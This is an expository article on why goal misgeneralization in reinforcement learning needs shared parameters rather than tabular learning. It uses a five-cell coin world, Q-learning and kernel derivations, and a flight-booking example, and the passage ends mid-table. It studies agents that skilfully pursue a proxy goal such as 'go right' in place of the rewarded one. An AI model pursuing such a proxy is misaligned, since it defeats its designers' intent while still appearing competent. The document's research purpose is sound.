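# Why goal misgeneralization requires function approximation rather than tabular learning

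## The claim, its terms and a five-cell example

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring it reward. Goal misgeneralization is a failure in which a trained program, in a situation that training did not contain, still acts with skill but pursues something other than what its designers rewarded. Researchers have observed this in neural networks. Older and simpler learners keep a separate record for every situation, and there is a short argument that they cannot fail in this way. Stating that argument correctly requires defining its terms with some care.

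### Tables and function approximators

Sutton and Barto (2018), in the standard textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, describe a loop between an agent (the learner and decision maker) and its environment. At each time step the agent receives the environment's state and picks an action. One step later it receives a number, the reward, and finds itself in a new state. The state must contain everything about the situation that affects later rewards and states. If the agent earns reward for reaching a coin in a maze, the state must include both the coin's position and the agent's. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of the agent taking each action in each state.

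The reward defines the goal. What counts is the total over time, which the textbook calls the return and usually writes as a discounted sum:

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

The discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much a later reward is worth now. An agent with γ near 1 is farsighted, while one with γ at 0 is what Sutton and Barto call "myopic" and considers only the very next reward. The action value of an action a in a state s is the return the agent can expect if it takes a in s and then follows its policy. Learners keep estimates of these values, conventionally written Q(s, a), and a learner with good estimates can act well by taking the action with the highest estimate.

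The simplest place to keep the estimates is a table with one entry for each pair of state and action. Suppose the agent has taken action a in state s, and what followed suggests that the value should have been u. A tabular learner then moves that one entry a fraction α of the way toward u:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [u − Q(s, a)]

Every other entry stays the same. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives this independence between entries as the reason some standard methods can converge exactly to the true values on a table.

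Tabular learning fails when there are too many states. Sutton and Barto note that there are far more possible camera images than atoms in the universe, and in problems of that kind almost every state the agent meets is new to it. *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) explains that when the agent visits each state at most once, a policy read from a table of value estimates does no better than a random one.

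A function approximator is the usual remedy. It computes its values, or its policy, from a limited set of adjustable numbers (parameters, or weights) that many states have in common. The plainest version is a weighted sum,

Q(s, a) = w₁x₁(s, a) + w₂x₂(s, a) + … + w_d x_d(s, a),

where the x's are features, that is, measurable properties of the state and the action, and the w's are the weights that training adjusts. A neural network is a much more elaborate version of the same idea. There are typically far fewer weights than states, so a change to one weight alters the estimates for many states at once. This is the whole purpose of the device: experience in some states is meant to guide behaviour in others.

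Strictly speaking, a table is a kind of function approximator. Sutton and Barto set readers the exercise of showing that it is a special case of the weighted sum. If each state has its own feature, equal to 1 in that state and 0 everywhere else, the formula reduces to a list of separate entries. Because the terms overlap, "function approximator" in the claim at issue means a learner whose parameters serve several states, and "table" means a learner with an independent entry for each state.

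### Skilled pursuit of the wrong goal

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) presented the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization. The best known uses a simple video game called CoinRun. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent earned reward only by reaching it. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and made its way competently to the end of the level.

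The reward in that game correctly expressed the intended goal of reaching the coin, but the agent appeared to pursue a proxy goal, moving right. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) defines a proxy goal as a reward function whose best behaviour resembles that of the true goal in most training situations but differs radically from it in some new ones. A state in which the two goals call for different actions is a distinguishing state. A CoinRun level with the coin halfway along would have supplied many of these, but the agent's original training included no such level.

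Goal misgeneralization is therefore a different problem from a badly written reward. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) argues that a learner can receive correct feedback throughout training and still behave as though it were optimizing something else. This happens because several goals fit the feedback equally well.

Goal misgeneralization also differs from a capability failure, in which an agent in a new situation pursues no goal competently and may wander about or get stuck. Shah and colleagues produced a capability failure by turning an agent's view of its world upside down, after which it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. Abdel Sadek and colleagues trace the contrast to Paul Christiano, who in 2018 separated "benign" generalization failures, in which the agent is no longer capable, from "malign" ones, in which it is capable but aims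 at the wrong thing. The labels reflect a difference in stakes, since an incompetent agent causes accidents, while one that has kept its skills can use them to reach arbitrarily bad states, as Langosco and colleagues warn.

The published definitions of goal misgeneralization differ. Langosco and colleagues define it for deep reinforcement learning agents, which are neural networks. Under that definition the claim would be true automatically, because a table is not a neural network and so could never show goal misgeneralization. Shah and colleagues' definition covers any learning system, so it is the one to use if the claim is to be more than a matter of definition. They also require that the system still be capable of the intended goal in the new situation. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that neither paper formally fixes how low a reward must be to count as low, and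 the test for competent behaviour raises further difficulties. For a first statement of the claim, it is enough to define goal misgeneralization in words as the skilled pursuit of a proxy goal, outside the training situations, by a learner that trained on a correct reward.

### Two prerequisites

Langosco and colleagues name two conditions without which they would not expect the failure:

- The training environment must be diverse enough for the agent to learn robust skills.
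- There must be a proxy that goes along with the intended goal in training and comes apart from it in the test environment.

They argue that without diversity, learning algorithms tend to memorize simple sequences of actions, which fail as soon as anything changes. As for the proxy, they assume the policy scored well in training, so whatever goal it pursues must have agreed with the intended one there.

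They call the two conditions necessary but "by no means sufficient", since an agent can satisfy both and still learn the intended goal. They think the goal it learns depends mostly on inductive biases, the tendencies of a model and its training algorithm to favor some solutions over others that fit the same data. They expect the agent to learn a proxy when the proxy uses simpler features than the intended goal or offers more frequent reward.

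Both conditions concern the environment, but a diverse training environment produces robust skills only in a learner that can apply what it learned in one state to another. Deep networks do this by default, so nobody who trains one needs to list it as a separate condition. It does need to be stated for tabular learning, so the claim in effect adds a third prerequisite, that the learner can generalize across states.

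### Five cells in a row

The example world is a row of five cells, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right, with an agent in one cell and a coin in another. The agent has two actions, left and right. A state is a pair (agent's cell, coin's cell), so (3, 5) means the agent is in cell 3 and the coin is in cell 5. Langosco and colleagues describe the states of one of their small grid environments in the same way, by the positions of the agent and the goal.

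The agent gets +1 for an action that points toward the coin and −1 for one that points away. If it tries to move into a wall, it stays where it is, but the reward still depends on the direction. The agent starts in cell 3, and the episode (one run) ends when it reaches the coin.

The coin is always in cell 5 during training and in cell 1 at test. The intended goal is "go to the coin" and the proxy is "go right". There are 25 possible pairs of agent and coin positions. The episode ends in the five where the agent is on the coin, so the agent has to choose an action in the other 20 states, and a table of action values has 40 entries. Training can reach only four of these 20 states, and the test can reach only four others.

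| | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Coin's cell | 5 | 1 |
| States in which the agent must act | (1, 5), (2, 5), (3, 5), (4, 5) | (2, 1), (3, 1), (4, 1), (5, 1) |
| "Go to the coin" calls for | right | left |
| "Go right" calls for | right | right |
| Reward for right | +1 | −1 |
| Reward for left | −1 | +1 |

The training and test states do not overlap. The two goals agree in every training state and disagree in all four test states, which makes all four distinguishing states. The example meets the second prerequisite of Langosco and colleagues in its most extreme form.

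The learner predicts only immediate reward (γ = 0), so the target u in the update rule is the reward the agent received, +1 or −1. This simplification doesn't change the best move, because in a world like this one a step toward the coin is best at any discount rate. A learner with γ above 0 usually builds its targets partly from its own estimates for the next state, so information passes from state to state along the agent's path. With γ = 0 this doesn't happen, so if training with the coin in cell 5 changes a value estimate for some state with the coin in cell 1, the cause must be a parameter that the two states share.

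If the agent tries both actions often enough in each of the four training states, any sensible learner, tabular or otherwise, will estimate about +1 for right and −1 for left in all four. It will then walk from cell 3 to the coin in two steps. Its training score does not show which goal it has learned.

The possible outcomes are easy to tell apart at test. An agent with the intended goal steps left twice and collects +2. An agent that pursues the proxy steps right twice, reaches the wall at cell 5 and keeps pushing against it, receiving -1 per step until the episode ends. An agent with a capability failure would walk in no consistent direction and might eventually reach the coin by chance, which the proxy-driven agent never would.

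The example fits the first prerequisite poorly. Training has little diversity, with one coin position and four cells, and the only skill the agent shows is walking steadily in one direction. The example can illustrate how values do or do not carry over between states, but it isn't suited to deciding how much competence "skilled" requires.

### The claim and two rivals

The claim is that training can make a learner skilfully pursue a proxy goal in states it never visited only if some of the parameters that training changed also govern its behaviour in those states. Sharing parameters between states is therefore necessary but not sufficient, since a learner with shared parameters may pursue the proxy in the new states, the intended goal, or no coherent goal at all.

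The claim concerns only what training produces, so a preference for going right that a programmer wrote into the learner beforehand is not a counterexample. It also covers only states that the learner never visited. Situations that were merely rare in training are usually considered outside the training distribution too, but training has changed the table's entries for them, so the claim does not cover them.

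In this form, the claim is an inference from published results and does not appear to have a standard name or a paper of its own. Textbooks cover how tables update, while research on goal misgeneralization has dealt almost entirely with neural networks. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) suggests why the two topics have seldom been studied together: many reinforcement learning problems, including tabular ones, come with the assumption that after training the agent will encounter only states it encountered during training. Under that assumption, the agent never meets a new state in which its goal could misgeneralize.

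Shah and colleagues write that goal misgeneralization can arise in any learning process, but their example is consistent with the claim that it requires function approximation. In the example, an assistant books flights for a user called Alice and learns her preferences as three weights, for cost, number of stops and night travel. Alice dislikes all three, with weights of −1, −5 and −3. In both training examples she picks a nonstop night flight over alternatives with a stop, and the weights 1, −5 and 2 explain those choices just as well. An assistant that learns those weights instead later books an expensive night flight, the worst available option by Alice's preferences. The assistant has no neural network, so the failure does not require deep learning. But it scores every flight with the same three weights, which is a clear case of parameter sharing.

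One of the two more serious objections is that merging states is enough for goal misgeneralization, even in a table. In the five-cell world, a table that records only the agent's cell makes (3, 5) and (3, 1) share an entry, without using weights or ordinary features. If a proxy can carry over to new states this way, "function approximation" may be the wrong name for what goal misgeneralization requires.

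The other rival view is that the training signal causes goal misgeneralization and the type of learner is irrelevant. If the rewards in training do not penalize the proxy, or penalize it too seldom to matter, then a policy that pursues the proxy everywhere is an acceptable solution to the training problem, however it is stored. Abdel Sadek and colleagues provide the mathematics for this view. Their policies can assign any action probabilities to situations, and a table can represent any such policy as well as a network can. Whether a table would ever *learn* a policy that pursues the proxy everywhere depends on what happens to the entries that training never updates.

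## The case for the claim: a table keeps its starting values in unvisited states

Before training, every entry in a table holds a starting value, usually zero. Training changes only the entries for situations the agent has experienced. The other entries keep their starting values, so when the agent relies on them, it acts as it would have without any training.

### The update changes only what the agent tried

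The standard tabular method is Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989. It uses the update rule given earlier, with a target u equal to the reward r that the agent just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state s′:

u = r + γ max_b Q(s′, b)

Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, add an explicit line for every entry other than the one that the agent tried at step n:

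Qₙ(s, a) = Qₙ₋₁(s, a)

If the agent never takes action a in state s, this line applies at every step, so the entry keeps its starting value, Q₀(s, a), however long training lasts.

The same paper illustrates this with a card game. A player writes each experience on a card and stacks the cards in order on top of a bottom card that lists the starting values. To find out what action a is worth in state s, the player searches down from the top for a card with that state and action. At each match, the player replays the recorded experience with probability α and otherwise keeps searching. Watkins and Dayan prove that the best expected score in this game is exactly the number in the table. If the agent never tried an action in a state, the deck has no matching card, so the search always ends at the bottom card and the score is the starting value.

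Watkins and Dayan sketch how to extend their proof to versions of Q-learning that change many entries at each step. The argument still holds for these versions, because each change to the entry for a state and action uses an occasion when the agent took that action in that state.

In their main theorem, Watkins and Dayan prove that the table's values converge to the true optimal values with probability 1 under three conditions. Rewards must be bounded. Each entry's learning rates must have an infinite sum but a finite sum of squares, so that they shrink, but not too fast. Most importantly, the agent must take every action in every state infinitely often. Watkins and Dayan acknowledge that this last condition may seem strong, but they argue that no method could guarantee an optimal policy under a weaker one when outcomes are random.

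In the five-cell world, training with the coin in cell 5 can meet the condition for only eight of the 40 entries, so the theorem does not cover the other 32. Those entries keep their starting values because the update changes an entry only when the agent takes the corresponding action in the corresponding state. The lack of a guarantee would not show this by itself, since entries without one could still change.

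### The average update

Achiam, Knight and Abbeel (2019), in *Towards Characterizing Divergence in Deep Q-Learning*, reach the same result for a whole table at once. They wanted to explain why Q-learning with neural networks sometimes produces absurdly high value estimates, and they began with simpler cases. For a table, the expected result of one update is

Q + α D_ρ (T*Q − Q)

The symbols have the following meanings:

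- Q is the whole table written as a column of numbers, 40 of them in the five-cell world.
- α is the step size.
- ρ(s, a) is the share of the training data in which the agent took action a in state s.
- D_ρ is a square matrix with these shares on its diagonal and zeros everywhere else.
- T*Q is the column of expected targets. For each pair it holds the expected reward plus γ times the highest current entry for the next state, averaged over the possible next states.

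Since D_ρ is diagonal, the formula splits into a separate equation for each entry:

new Q(s, a) = Q(s, a) + α ρ(s, a) [T*Q(s, a) − Q(s, a)]

If ρ(s, a) is 0, the entry doesn't change, no matter how large the error in the brackets. For example, in state (3, 1), where the coin is on the left, the correct value for the action "right" is −1. The table holds 0, so the entry is off by 1, but it stays at 0 because this pair never occurs in the training data.

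In Lemma 2, Achiam and colleagues give conditions under which the starting values eventually stop mattering. An update is a contraction if it brings any two tables closer together by at least a fixed factor, where the distance between tables is the largest gap between matching entries. Repeating a contraction leads to the same final table from any starting point. The lemma proves that the tabular update is a contraction that leads to the true optimal values when every ρ(s, a) is above 0 and α is below 1 divided by the largest ρ(s, a). If even one ρ(s, a) is 0, the update is no longer a contraction, because training never changes that entry, and two tables that start with different values there will always differ by the same amount in that entry.

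Achiam and colleagues note, however, that when γ is above 0, a wrong starting value can affect entries that training does update, because it enters their targets. This can happen when the agent reaches a state but never tries one of the actions there. Goal misgeneralization in unvisited states would need influence in the opposite direction, from what the agent experienced to what it did not. For function approximators, the formula has an extra factor, the kernel, which allows this.

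### Tables of preferences

Some learners store no values and adjust their policy directly. The tabular version keeps a preference θ(s, a) for each pair and converts the preferences in a state into probabilities with a function called softmax:

π(a | s) = exp θ(s, a) / Σ_b exp θ(s, b)

Equal preferences give equal probabilities. Training adjusts the preferences in whatever direction raises V, the expected return from the states in which episodes start. Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, give the gradient for a single preference:

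∂V/∂θ(s, a) = 1/(1 − γ) · d(s) · π(a | s) · A(s, a)

The advantage A(s, a) is how much better action a is in state s than the policy's average there. The factor d(s) measures how often the policy visits s, weighting early visits more than late ones. If the policy never visits s, d(s) is 0, so the gradient is 0 for every action in s, even where the advantage is large. A common variant of the method adds a bonus for randomness in the policy, and the gradient that Mei and colleagues derive for it contains the same factor d(s).

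This applies to the five cells only if γ is above 0, because at γ = 0 only the first state of each episode has a positive d(s). At γ = 0.9, for example, d(s) is positive in all four training states and zero in the four test states. If the preferences in the test states start out equal, they stay equal, so the agent goes left or right there with probability ½ each.

Mei and colleagues' convergence proof assumes that every state has some chance of starting an episode. To show what can go wrong otherwise, they describe a world in which every action leaves the agent in its current state. If episodes never start in one of the states, the gradient for that state is zero whatever the parameters, and training can settle on a policy that is not optimal. Similarly, no action in the five-cell world moves the coin, so no path leads from the training states to the test states.

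In states that the policy rarely visits, the preferences do change, but slowly. *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* (2021) begins its proof by bounding how often the policy visits each state, because the size of the gradient depends heavily on that frequency.

### Fourteen steps to the coin

Return to the table of values, with γ = 0 and every entry starting at zero. If the reward for an action is always r, then after k visits its entry stands at

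r [1 − (1 − α)ᵏ]

With α = 0.1 and 50 visits, the table entries in each training state are 0.995 for right and −0.995 for left. The test states are never visited during training, so k is 0 and every entry stays at 0.

| States | Entry for left | Entry for right |
|---|---|---|
| Coin in cell 5, agent in cells 1 to 4 | about −1 | about +1 |
| Coin in cell 1, agent in cells 2 to 5 | 0 | 0 |

If learning stops before the test and the agent picks at random between equal entries, it moves left or right with equal probability until it reaches the coin. To find out how long this takes, let m₅ be the average number of steps from cell 5 to cell 4, m₄ the average from cell 4 to cell 3, and so on.

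In cell 5 the agent moves left half the time. Otherwise it bumps into the wall and has to try again, so m₅ = 1 + ½ m₅, which gives m₅ = 2. In cell 4, half the time one step is enough. The other half, the agent lands in cell 5 and must first get back to cell 4 and then start over:

m₄ = 1 + ½ (m₅ + m₄), so m₄ = m₅ + 2 = 4

The same reasoning gives m₃ = 6 and m₂ = 8. The agent starts in cell 3 and has to reach cell 2 and then cell 1, which takes 6 + 8 = 14 steps on average. An agent with the intended goal needs two steps, and one that pursues the proxy never arrives. The wandering agent's rewards average zero, since each step is as likely to earn +1 as −1.

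This is a capability failure, though a single short episode may not reveal it. In a quarter of episodes, the agent goes left twice by chance and reaches the coin as fast as possible. In another quarter, it starts by going right twice, as an agent pursuing the proxy would. We would need to watch many episodes or inspect the table's entries to see that the agent prefers neither direction.

### When ties always go right

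Choosing at random between equal entries is only one possible design decision. Koenig and Simmons's *Exploration with and without a Map* studies a version of Q-learning that allows any rule for breaking ties, such as always going right. A programmer could adopt that rule unintentionally by listing "right" first and using a routine that returns the first of several equal maxima.

At test, this agent moves steadily right from cell 3 to cell 5 and then keeps pushing against the wall. Every move matches the proxy. Its training reward was correct, and it learned to reach the coin in training. Anyone who saw only this test would reasonably report goal misgeneralization, even though the agent uses a table with no parameter sharing.

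The claim excludes preferences that a programmer wrote in beforehand, so applying it requires a way to recognize them. One way is to train a second agent in a mirror image of the original world, with the coin always in cell 1 during training and in cell 5 at test. The starting values and the tie-breaking rule stay the same. The proxy that correlates with the coin in training is now "go left", so if training produced the first agent's tendency to go right, the second agent should tend to go left. A default action should stay the same, because it doesn't depend on where the coin was.

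| Agent | Original test, coin in cell 1 | Mirrored test, coin in cell 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Learned the intended goal | goes left, reaches the coin | goes right, reaches the coin |
| Learned the proxy | goes right, never arrives | goes left, never arrives |
| Table, ties always go right | goes right, never arrives | goes right, reaches the coin |
| Table, ties broken at random | wanders, 14 steps on average | wanders, 14 steps on average |

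The table that always goes right fails the original test and passes the mirrored one perfectly. The tie-breaking rule explains both results, so it would be wrong to infer a proxy goal from the failure or the intended goal from the success.

A table also allows an easier check, running the test before any training. The agent will make the same moves as it does after training, because training changes none of the entries it reads during the test.

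### Starting values other than zero

Designers often start a table at some number other than zero to influence how the agent explores. Optimistic starting values are higher than the returns the agent is likely to get, so untried actions look attractive. Pessimistic values are lower than those returns. If all entries start at the same number, whether optimistic or pessimistic, left and right are still tied in every test state. The agent of the previous examples then behaves as before, because its choice depends on the difference between the actions' values within a state. If every "right" entry instead starts slightly higher than the "left" entry for the same state, the table has another form of default action, which the mirror test detects in the same way.

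Starting values drawn at random are more awkward. Each test state then has its own arbitrary favourite action, and once learning stops, the agent follows these favourites mechanically. If left and right are equally likely to be the favourite in each cell, there are three possible outcomes from cell 3:

- With probability 1/4, the favourites in cells 3 and 2 are both left and the agent reaches the coin in two steps.
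- With probability 1/8, the favourites in cells 3, 4 and 5 are all right and the agent ends up pushing against the wall.
- With probability 5/8, the agent gets caught between two neighbouring cells and moves back and forth forever.

One in eight such tables would therefore appear to pursue the proxy. A single mirrored run could also mislead, because the mirrored test uses different table entries, whose highest-valued actions are also random. The chance that a table appears to pursue the proxy in both tests is 1/64. Repeating both runs with new starting values would settle whether the agent learns the proxy, because an agent that reliably does so will reverse its behaviour in the mirrored test nearly every time.

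Research on exploration offers some independent support for the argument about tables. In *Optimistic Exploration even with a Pessimistic Initialisation*, Rashid, Peng and colleagues (2020) explain that optimistic starting values drive exploration only if the values of untried actions stay high until the agent tries them, which a table guarantees. When they set ten neural networks to start with high outputs and trained them on a few data points, the outputs elsewhere also changed, and differently from one network to the next. The researchers concluded that optimistic starting values were not a workable way to drive exploration in deep networks, and instead designed a separate bonus for rarely tried actions.

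### A table that goes on learning

The argument so far assumes that learning stops before the test. If learning continues and the test supplies rewards, the entries for a test state begin to change with the agent's first action there. The state has then been visited, so the claim no longer applies to it.

In the five-cell world with zero starting values, the agent needs only one try in each state to learn to go left. Going left raises the entry for left above zero, and going right lowers the entry for right below zero, so either way the agent chooses left the next time it is in that state. With random tie-breaking, the average time to the coin in the first test episode drops from 14 steps to about 4.6. Even the agent that always breaks ties to the right reaches the coin, after nine steps. It walks to the wall, bumps into it once, turns back, tries right one last time in cell 2 and then reaches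 the coin. From the second episode on, both agents need only two steps.

Koenig and Simmons report a more general result of this kind. They consider worlds with n states in which actions have fixed outcomes, every state is reachable from every other, and each action gives a reward of −1. An agent that starts with a table of zeros and updates it while acting reaches a goal within on the order of n³ steps, whatever the tie-breaking rule. Zero is an optimistic starting value in these worlds because every action leads to a loss.

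Pessimistic starting values can prevent this recovery. Suppose every entry starts at −2. Going right in a test state earns −1, which raises the entry for right above the entry for left, so the agent goes right again. Rashid and colleagues describe the same problem in a single state where one action gives a reward of 0.1 and the other gives 1. If both entries start at zero, an agent that always takes the action with the highest entry repeats whichever action it tried first. Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat, in *Reward function and initial values*, call the effect "moving round in circles". They analysed mazes where only the goal gives a reward, and left negative starting values out of their experiments because the agent took too long to reach the goal.

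In the five cells, an agent with entries starting at −2 and random tie-breaking always repeats its first choice in each test state. It therefore has the same odds as the table with random starting values, including one chance in eight of ending up against the wall. If ties always go right, it ends up there every time and stays, even though it is still learning and loses a point at every step. The mirror test gives the same result as before, since an agent with the same starting values and tie-breaking rule also goes right at test after training with the coin at the left end.

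## How shared parameters carry a goal or a proxy into new states

When the estimates for several states depend on the same weights, training in one state also changes the estimates for the others, including states the agent has never visited. The kernel measures the size and direction of these changes. In the five-cell world, the kernel alone determines whether a learner with only two weights, both starting at zero, goes to the coin, pushes against the wall or wanders.

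### From a change in weights to a change in values

A function approximator can change an estimate only by changing its weights. The update uses the gradient ∇Q(s, a), a list with one number for each weight, which is the rate at which Q(s, a) rises as that weight rises. If the agent took action a in state s and the target is u, the rule is

w ← w + α [u − Q(s, a)] ∇Q(s, a)

where w stands for the whole list of weights. The weights with the most influence on the estimate move the furthest.

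Achiam and colleagues work out what this does to the values. To follow the derivation, let i and j each stand for a pair of state and action. On average over the training data, one update changes the weights by

Δw = α Σⱼ ρⱼ (uⱼ − Qⱼ) ∇Qⱼ

Here ρⱼ is again the share of the training data that falls on pair j, and uⱼ is the expected target for that pair. Now take any pair i, whether or not it occurs in training. If the step is small, its value changes by approximately

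ΔQᵢ ≈ ∇Qᵢ · Δw

The dot means that we multiply matching numbers in the two lists and add up the results. Putting the expression for Δw into this one gives

ΔQᵢ ≈ α Σⱼ Kᵢⱼ ρⱼ (uⱼ − Qⱼ), with Kᵢⱼ = ∇Qᵢ · ∇Qⱼ

The number Kᵢⱼ is the kernel, called the "neural tangent kernel" for neural networks. If it is positive, an update that raises the value of pair j also raises the value of pair i. If it is negative, the same update lowers the value of pair i, and if it is zero, a small update has almost no effect on the value of pair i.

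Theorem 1 of Achiam and colleagues writes the result for all pairs at once. To leading order, the values after an update are

Q + α K D_ρ (T*Q − Q)

This is the formula for tables with one extra factor, K, a 40-by-40 matrix in the five-cell world. In a table, each value has its own parameter, so each gradient has a 1 in one place and zeros everywhere else. The inner product of two gradients is therefore 1 if they belong to the same pair and 0 otherwise, which makes K the identity matrix, so it has no effect. *Evolution of Q Values for Deep Q Learning in Stable Baselines* (Andrews, Dibek and Palyutina, 2020) notes that with an identity kernel a deep learner reverts to standard Q-learning.

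For a pair i that training never covers, ρᵢ is 0, so the diagonal entry Kᵢᵢ contributes nothing. Any change in the pair's value must come from off-diagonal entries that connect it to pairs in the training data. In a table those entries are all zero, so the value does not change.

The kernel formula leaves out terms that matter when steps are large, but the claim that sharing is necessary does not depend on this approximation. If training changes none of the parameters that enter Qᵢ, Qᵢ stays the same for any step size and any algorithm. We need the kernel to predict what a learner with shared parameters will do in a new state.

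There is no general guarantee that it will do the right thing. For weighted sums of features, Achiam and colleagues prove that repeated updates converge to the true optimal values if, besides a limit on the step size, every pair i satisfies

(1 + γ) Σⱼ |Kᵢⱼ| ρⱼ ≤ (1 − γ) Kᵢᵢ ρᵢ

where the sum leaves out j = i. They call this condition "extremely restrictive". For a pair outside the training data the right-hand side is zero, so the condition fails as soon as training changes that pair's value at all. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the new values may still turn out to be correct.

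### Two weights in the five-cell world

When a value is a weighted sum of features, its gradient with respect to the weights is the list of those features. Achiam and colleagues show that the kernel then stays constant throughout training and the formula is exact, so we can solve a small case by hand.

In this example, the learner has two features. The coin feature is +1 if the action points toward the coin and −1 if it points away. The direction feature is +c for right and −c for left, where c is a positive number that the designer chooses. The value of an action is w₁ times the coin feature plus w₂ times the direction feature.

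| Coin's cell and action | Coin feature | Direction feature | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin in cell 5, right | +1 | +c | w₁ + c w₂ |
| Coin in cell 5, left | −1 | −c | −w₁ − c w₂ |
| Coin in cell 1, right | −1 | +c | −w₁ + c w₂ |
| Coin in cell 1, left | +1 | −c | w₁ − c w₂ |

The agent's own cell does not affect the features, so these four rows cover all eight states that can occur in training or at test. In training, right earns +1 and left earns −1. Both rewards impose the same condition:

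w₁ + c w₂ = 1

One equation cannot determine two weights. The weights (1, 0) satisfy it and make the learner value only movement toward the coin, but the weights (0, 1/c) also satisfy it and make the learner value only movement to the right. Every mixture on the line between these two solutions also predicts the training rewards perfectly.

Gradient descent nevertheless ends at a single point on the line. Each update adds some multiple of (1, c) to the weights, because the features of every training pair are either (1, c) or (−1, −c). If the weights start at zero, they can only ever be a multiple of (1, c), and the one multiple that satisfies the training condition is

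w = (1, c) / (1 + c²)

With the coin in cell 1, the value of going right is therefore

−w₁ + c w₂ = (c² − 1) / (c² + 1)

The value of going left is the same number with the opposite sign.

| c | Final weights | Value of right, coin in cell 5 | Value of right, coin in cell 1 | Behaviour at test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | (0.2, 0.4) | 1 | 3/5 | goes right, pushes against the wall |
| 1 | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0 | wanders |
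| 1/2 | (0.8, 0.4) | 1 | −3/5 | goes left, reaches the coin |

All three learners share parameters between training and test states and fit the training rewards perfectly. One pursues the proxy and one pursues the intended goal. The one with c = 1 has a tie in every test state, so with random tie-breaking it wanders like the tabular learner. Sharing parameters is therefore not sufficient for goal misgeneralization.

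The choice of c does not change which value functions a learner can represent, because a smaller weight on a larger feature gives the same values. All three learners can therefore represent the value functions for both "go to the coin" and "go right", and they receive the same rewards in the same states. They differ in how strongly gradient descent relies on each feature, which is a simple form of inductive bias. The larger the direction feature, the more of the reward it accounts for before the coin feature has much effect.

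The learner with c = 2 also passes the mirror test for a learned proxy. If the coin is in cell 1 during training, the final weights are (0.2, −0.4). When the coin is in cell 5, the value of going right is then 0.2 − 0.8 = −3/5, so the agent goes left, away from the coin. The agent's preference reversed when the correlation in training reversed, so the preference cannot come from a default action. Before training, both weights are zero and the agent has no preference in either world.

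The agent's weights are 0.8 on the direction feature and 0.2 on the coin feature. In training, both features add to the value of going right. At test, the coin feature counts against going right, but 0.8 outweighs 0.2, so an agent that always takes the higher-valued action behaves exactly as it would if only the direction feature had any weight.

### One update at a time

The kernel shows how this preference builds up. With c = 2, the features of "right, coin in cell 5" are (1, 2), and the features of "right, coin in cell 1" are (−1, 2). The relevant kernel values are:

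- 1·1 + 2·2 = 5 between "right, coin in cell 5" and itself
- 1·(−1) + 2·2 = 3 between "right, coin in cell 5" and "right, coin in cell 1"
- 1·1 + 2·(−2) = −3 between "right, coin in cell 5" and "left, coin in cell 1"

An update that raises the value of going right by 5 units in a training state also raises it by 3 in a test state and lowers the value of going left there by 3. With a step size of 0.1, the agent's first reward for going right moves the weights from (0, 0) to (0.1, 0.2). The value of going right rises to 0.5 with the coin in cell 5 and to 0.3 with the coin in cell 1. After the next update the two values are 0.75 and 0.45, and they continue toward 1 and 0.6. After a single reward, the agent already prefers to walk away from a coin in cell 1, even though it has never seen a coin there.

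With c = 1/2, the training pair's kernel is 1.25 with itself and −0.75 with "right, coin in cell 1". Each reward for going right in training then lowers the value of going right when the coin is on the left, as a designer would want. With c = 1, the kernel between the two pairs is zero, so training on the first doesn't change the value of the second, even though both values depend on the same two weights.

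These examples start from zero weights. If they start elsewhere, updates still move them only along the direction (1, c), so with c = 2 the value of right at test ends at

its starting value + 3/5 × (the rise in the value of right in training)

For example, starting weights of (1, −0.5) give right a value of 0 in training and −2 at test. Training raises these values to 1 and −1.4, and at test the agent goes left to the coin despite the large direction feature. Here the starting weights decide the outcome. The same formula covers a table if we replace 3/5 with 0, which leaves only the starting value. Shah and colleagues note more generally that inductive biases and random effects, such as the initial parameters, influence which of several equally good solutions a learner finds.

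A learner that adjusts its policy directly gives a similar result. Suppose the weighted sum gives the preferences in the softmax formula and all preferences start equal. Every training update again moves the weights along (1, c). With c = 2, the gap between the preferences for right and left is always 3/5 as large at test as in training. When the agent goes right with probability 0.99 in training, it goes right with probability about 0.94 in test states it has never visited. With a table of preferences, the agent would still go right with probability ½ in those states.

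Sharing parameters also speeds up recovery if the agent keeps learning at test time. The learner with c = 2 predicts 0.6 for its first step to the right and receives −1. With a step size of 0.1, this error changes the weights from (0.2, 0.4) to (0.36, 0.08), which lowers the value of right to −0.2 in all four test states at once. The agent turns around in cell 4 and reaches the coin after four steps. The tabular learners that started at zero took longer on average because they had to try each test state separately.

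### Booking flights with three weights

The flight-booking assistant that Shah and colleagues describe shares parameters but does not use gradient descent. It searches through possible weights for cost, stops and night travel until it finds some that predict Alice's past choices. It then scores each available flight by the weighted sum of these features and books the one that scores highest.

Alice's two past choices were each between three flights. For her choices to have the highest scores, the weights must satisfy four inequalities:

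- 7w_cost + w_night ≥ 4w_cost + w_stops + w_night
- 7w_cost + w_night ≥ 8w_cost + w_stops
- 8w_cost + w_night ≥ 5w_cost + w_stops + w_night
- 8w_cost + w_night ≥ 7w_cost + w_stops

Both Alice's own weights (−1, −5 and −3) and the weights the assistant finds (1, −5 and 2) satisfy all four, as the scores show.

| Flight | Cost | Stops | Night | Score with Alice's weights | Score with the assistant's weights |
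|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trip 1, Alice's choice | 7 | 0 | yes | −10 | 9 |
| Trip 1, alternative | 4 | 1 | yes | −12 | 1 |
| Trip 1, alternative | 8 | 1 | no | −13 | 3 |
| Trip 2, Alice's choice | 8 | 0 | yes | −11 | 10 |
| Trip 2, alternative | 5 | 1 | yes | −13 | 2 |
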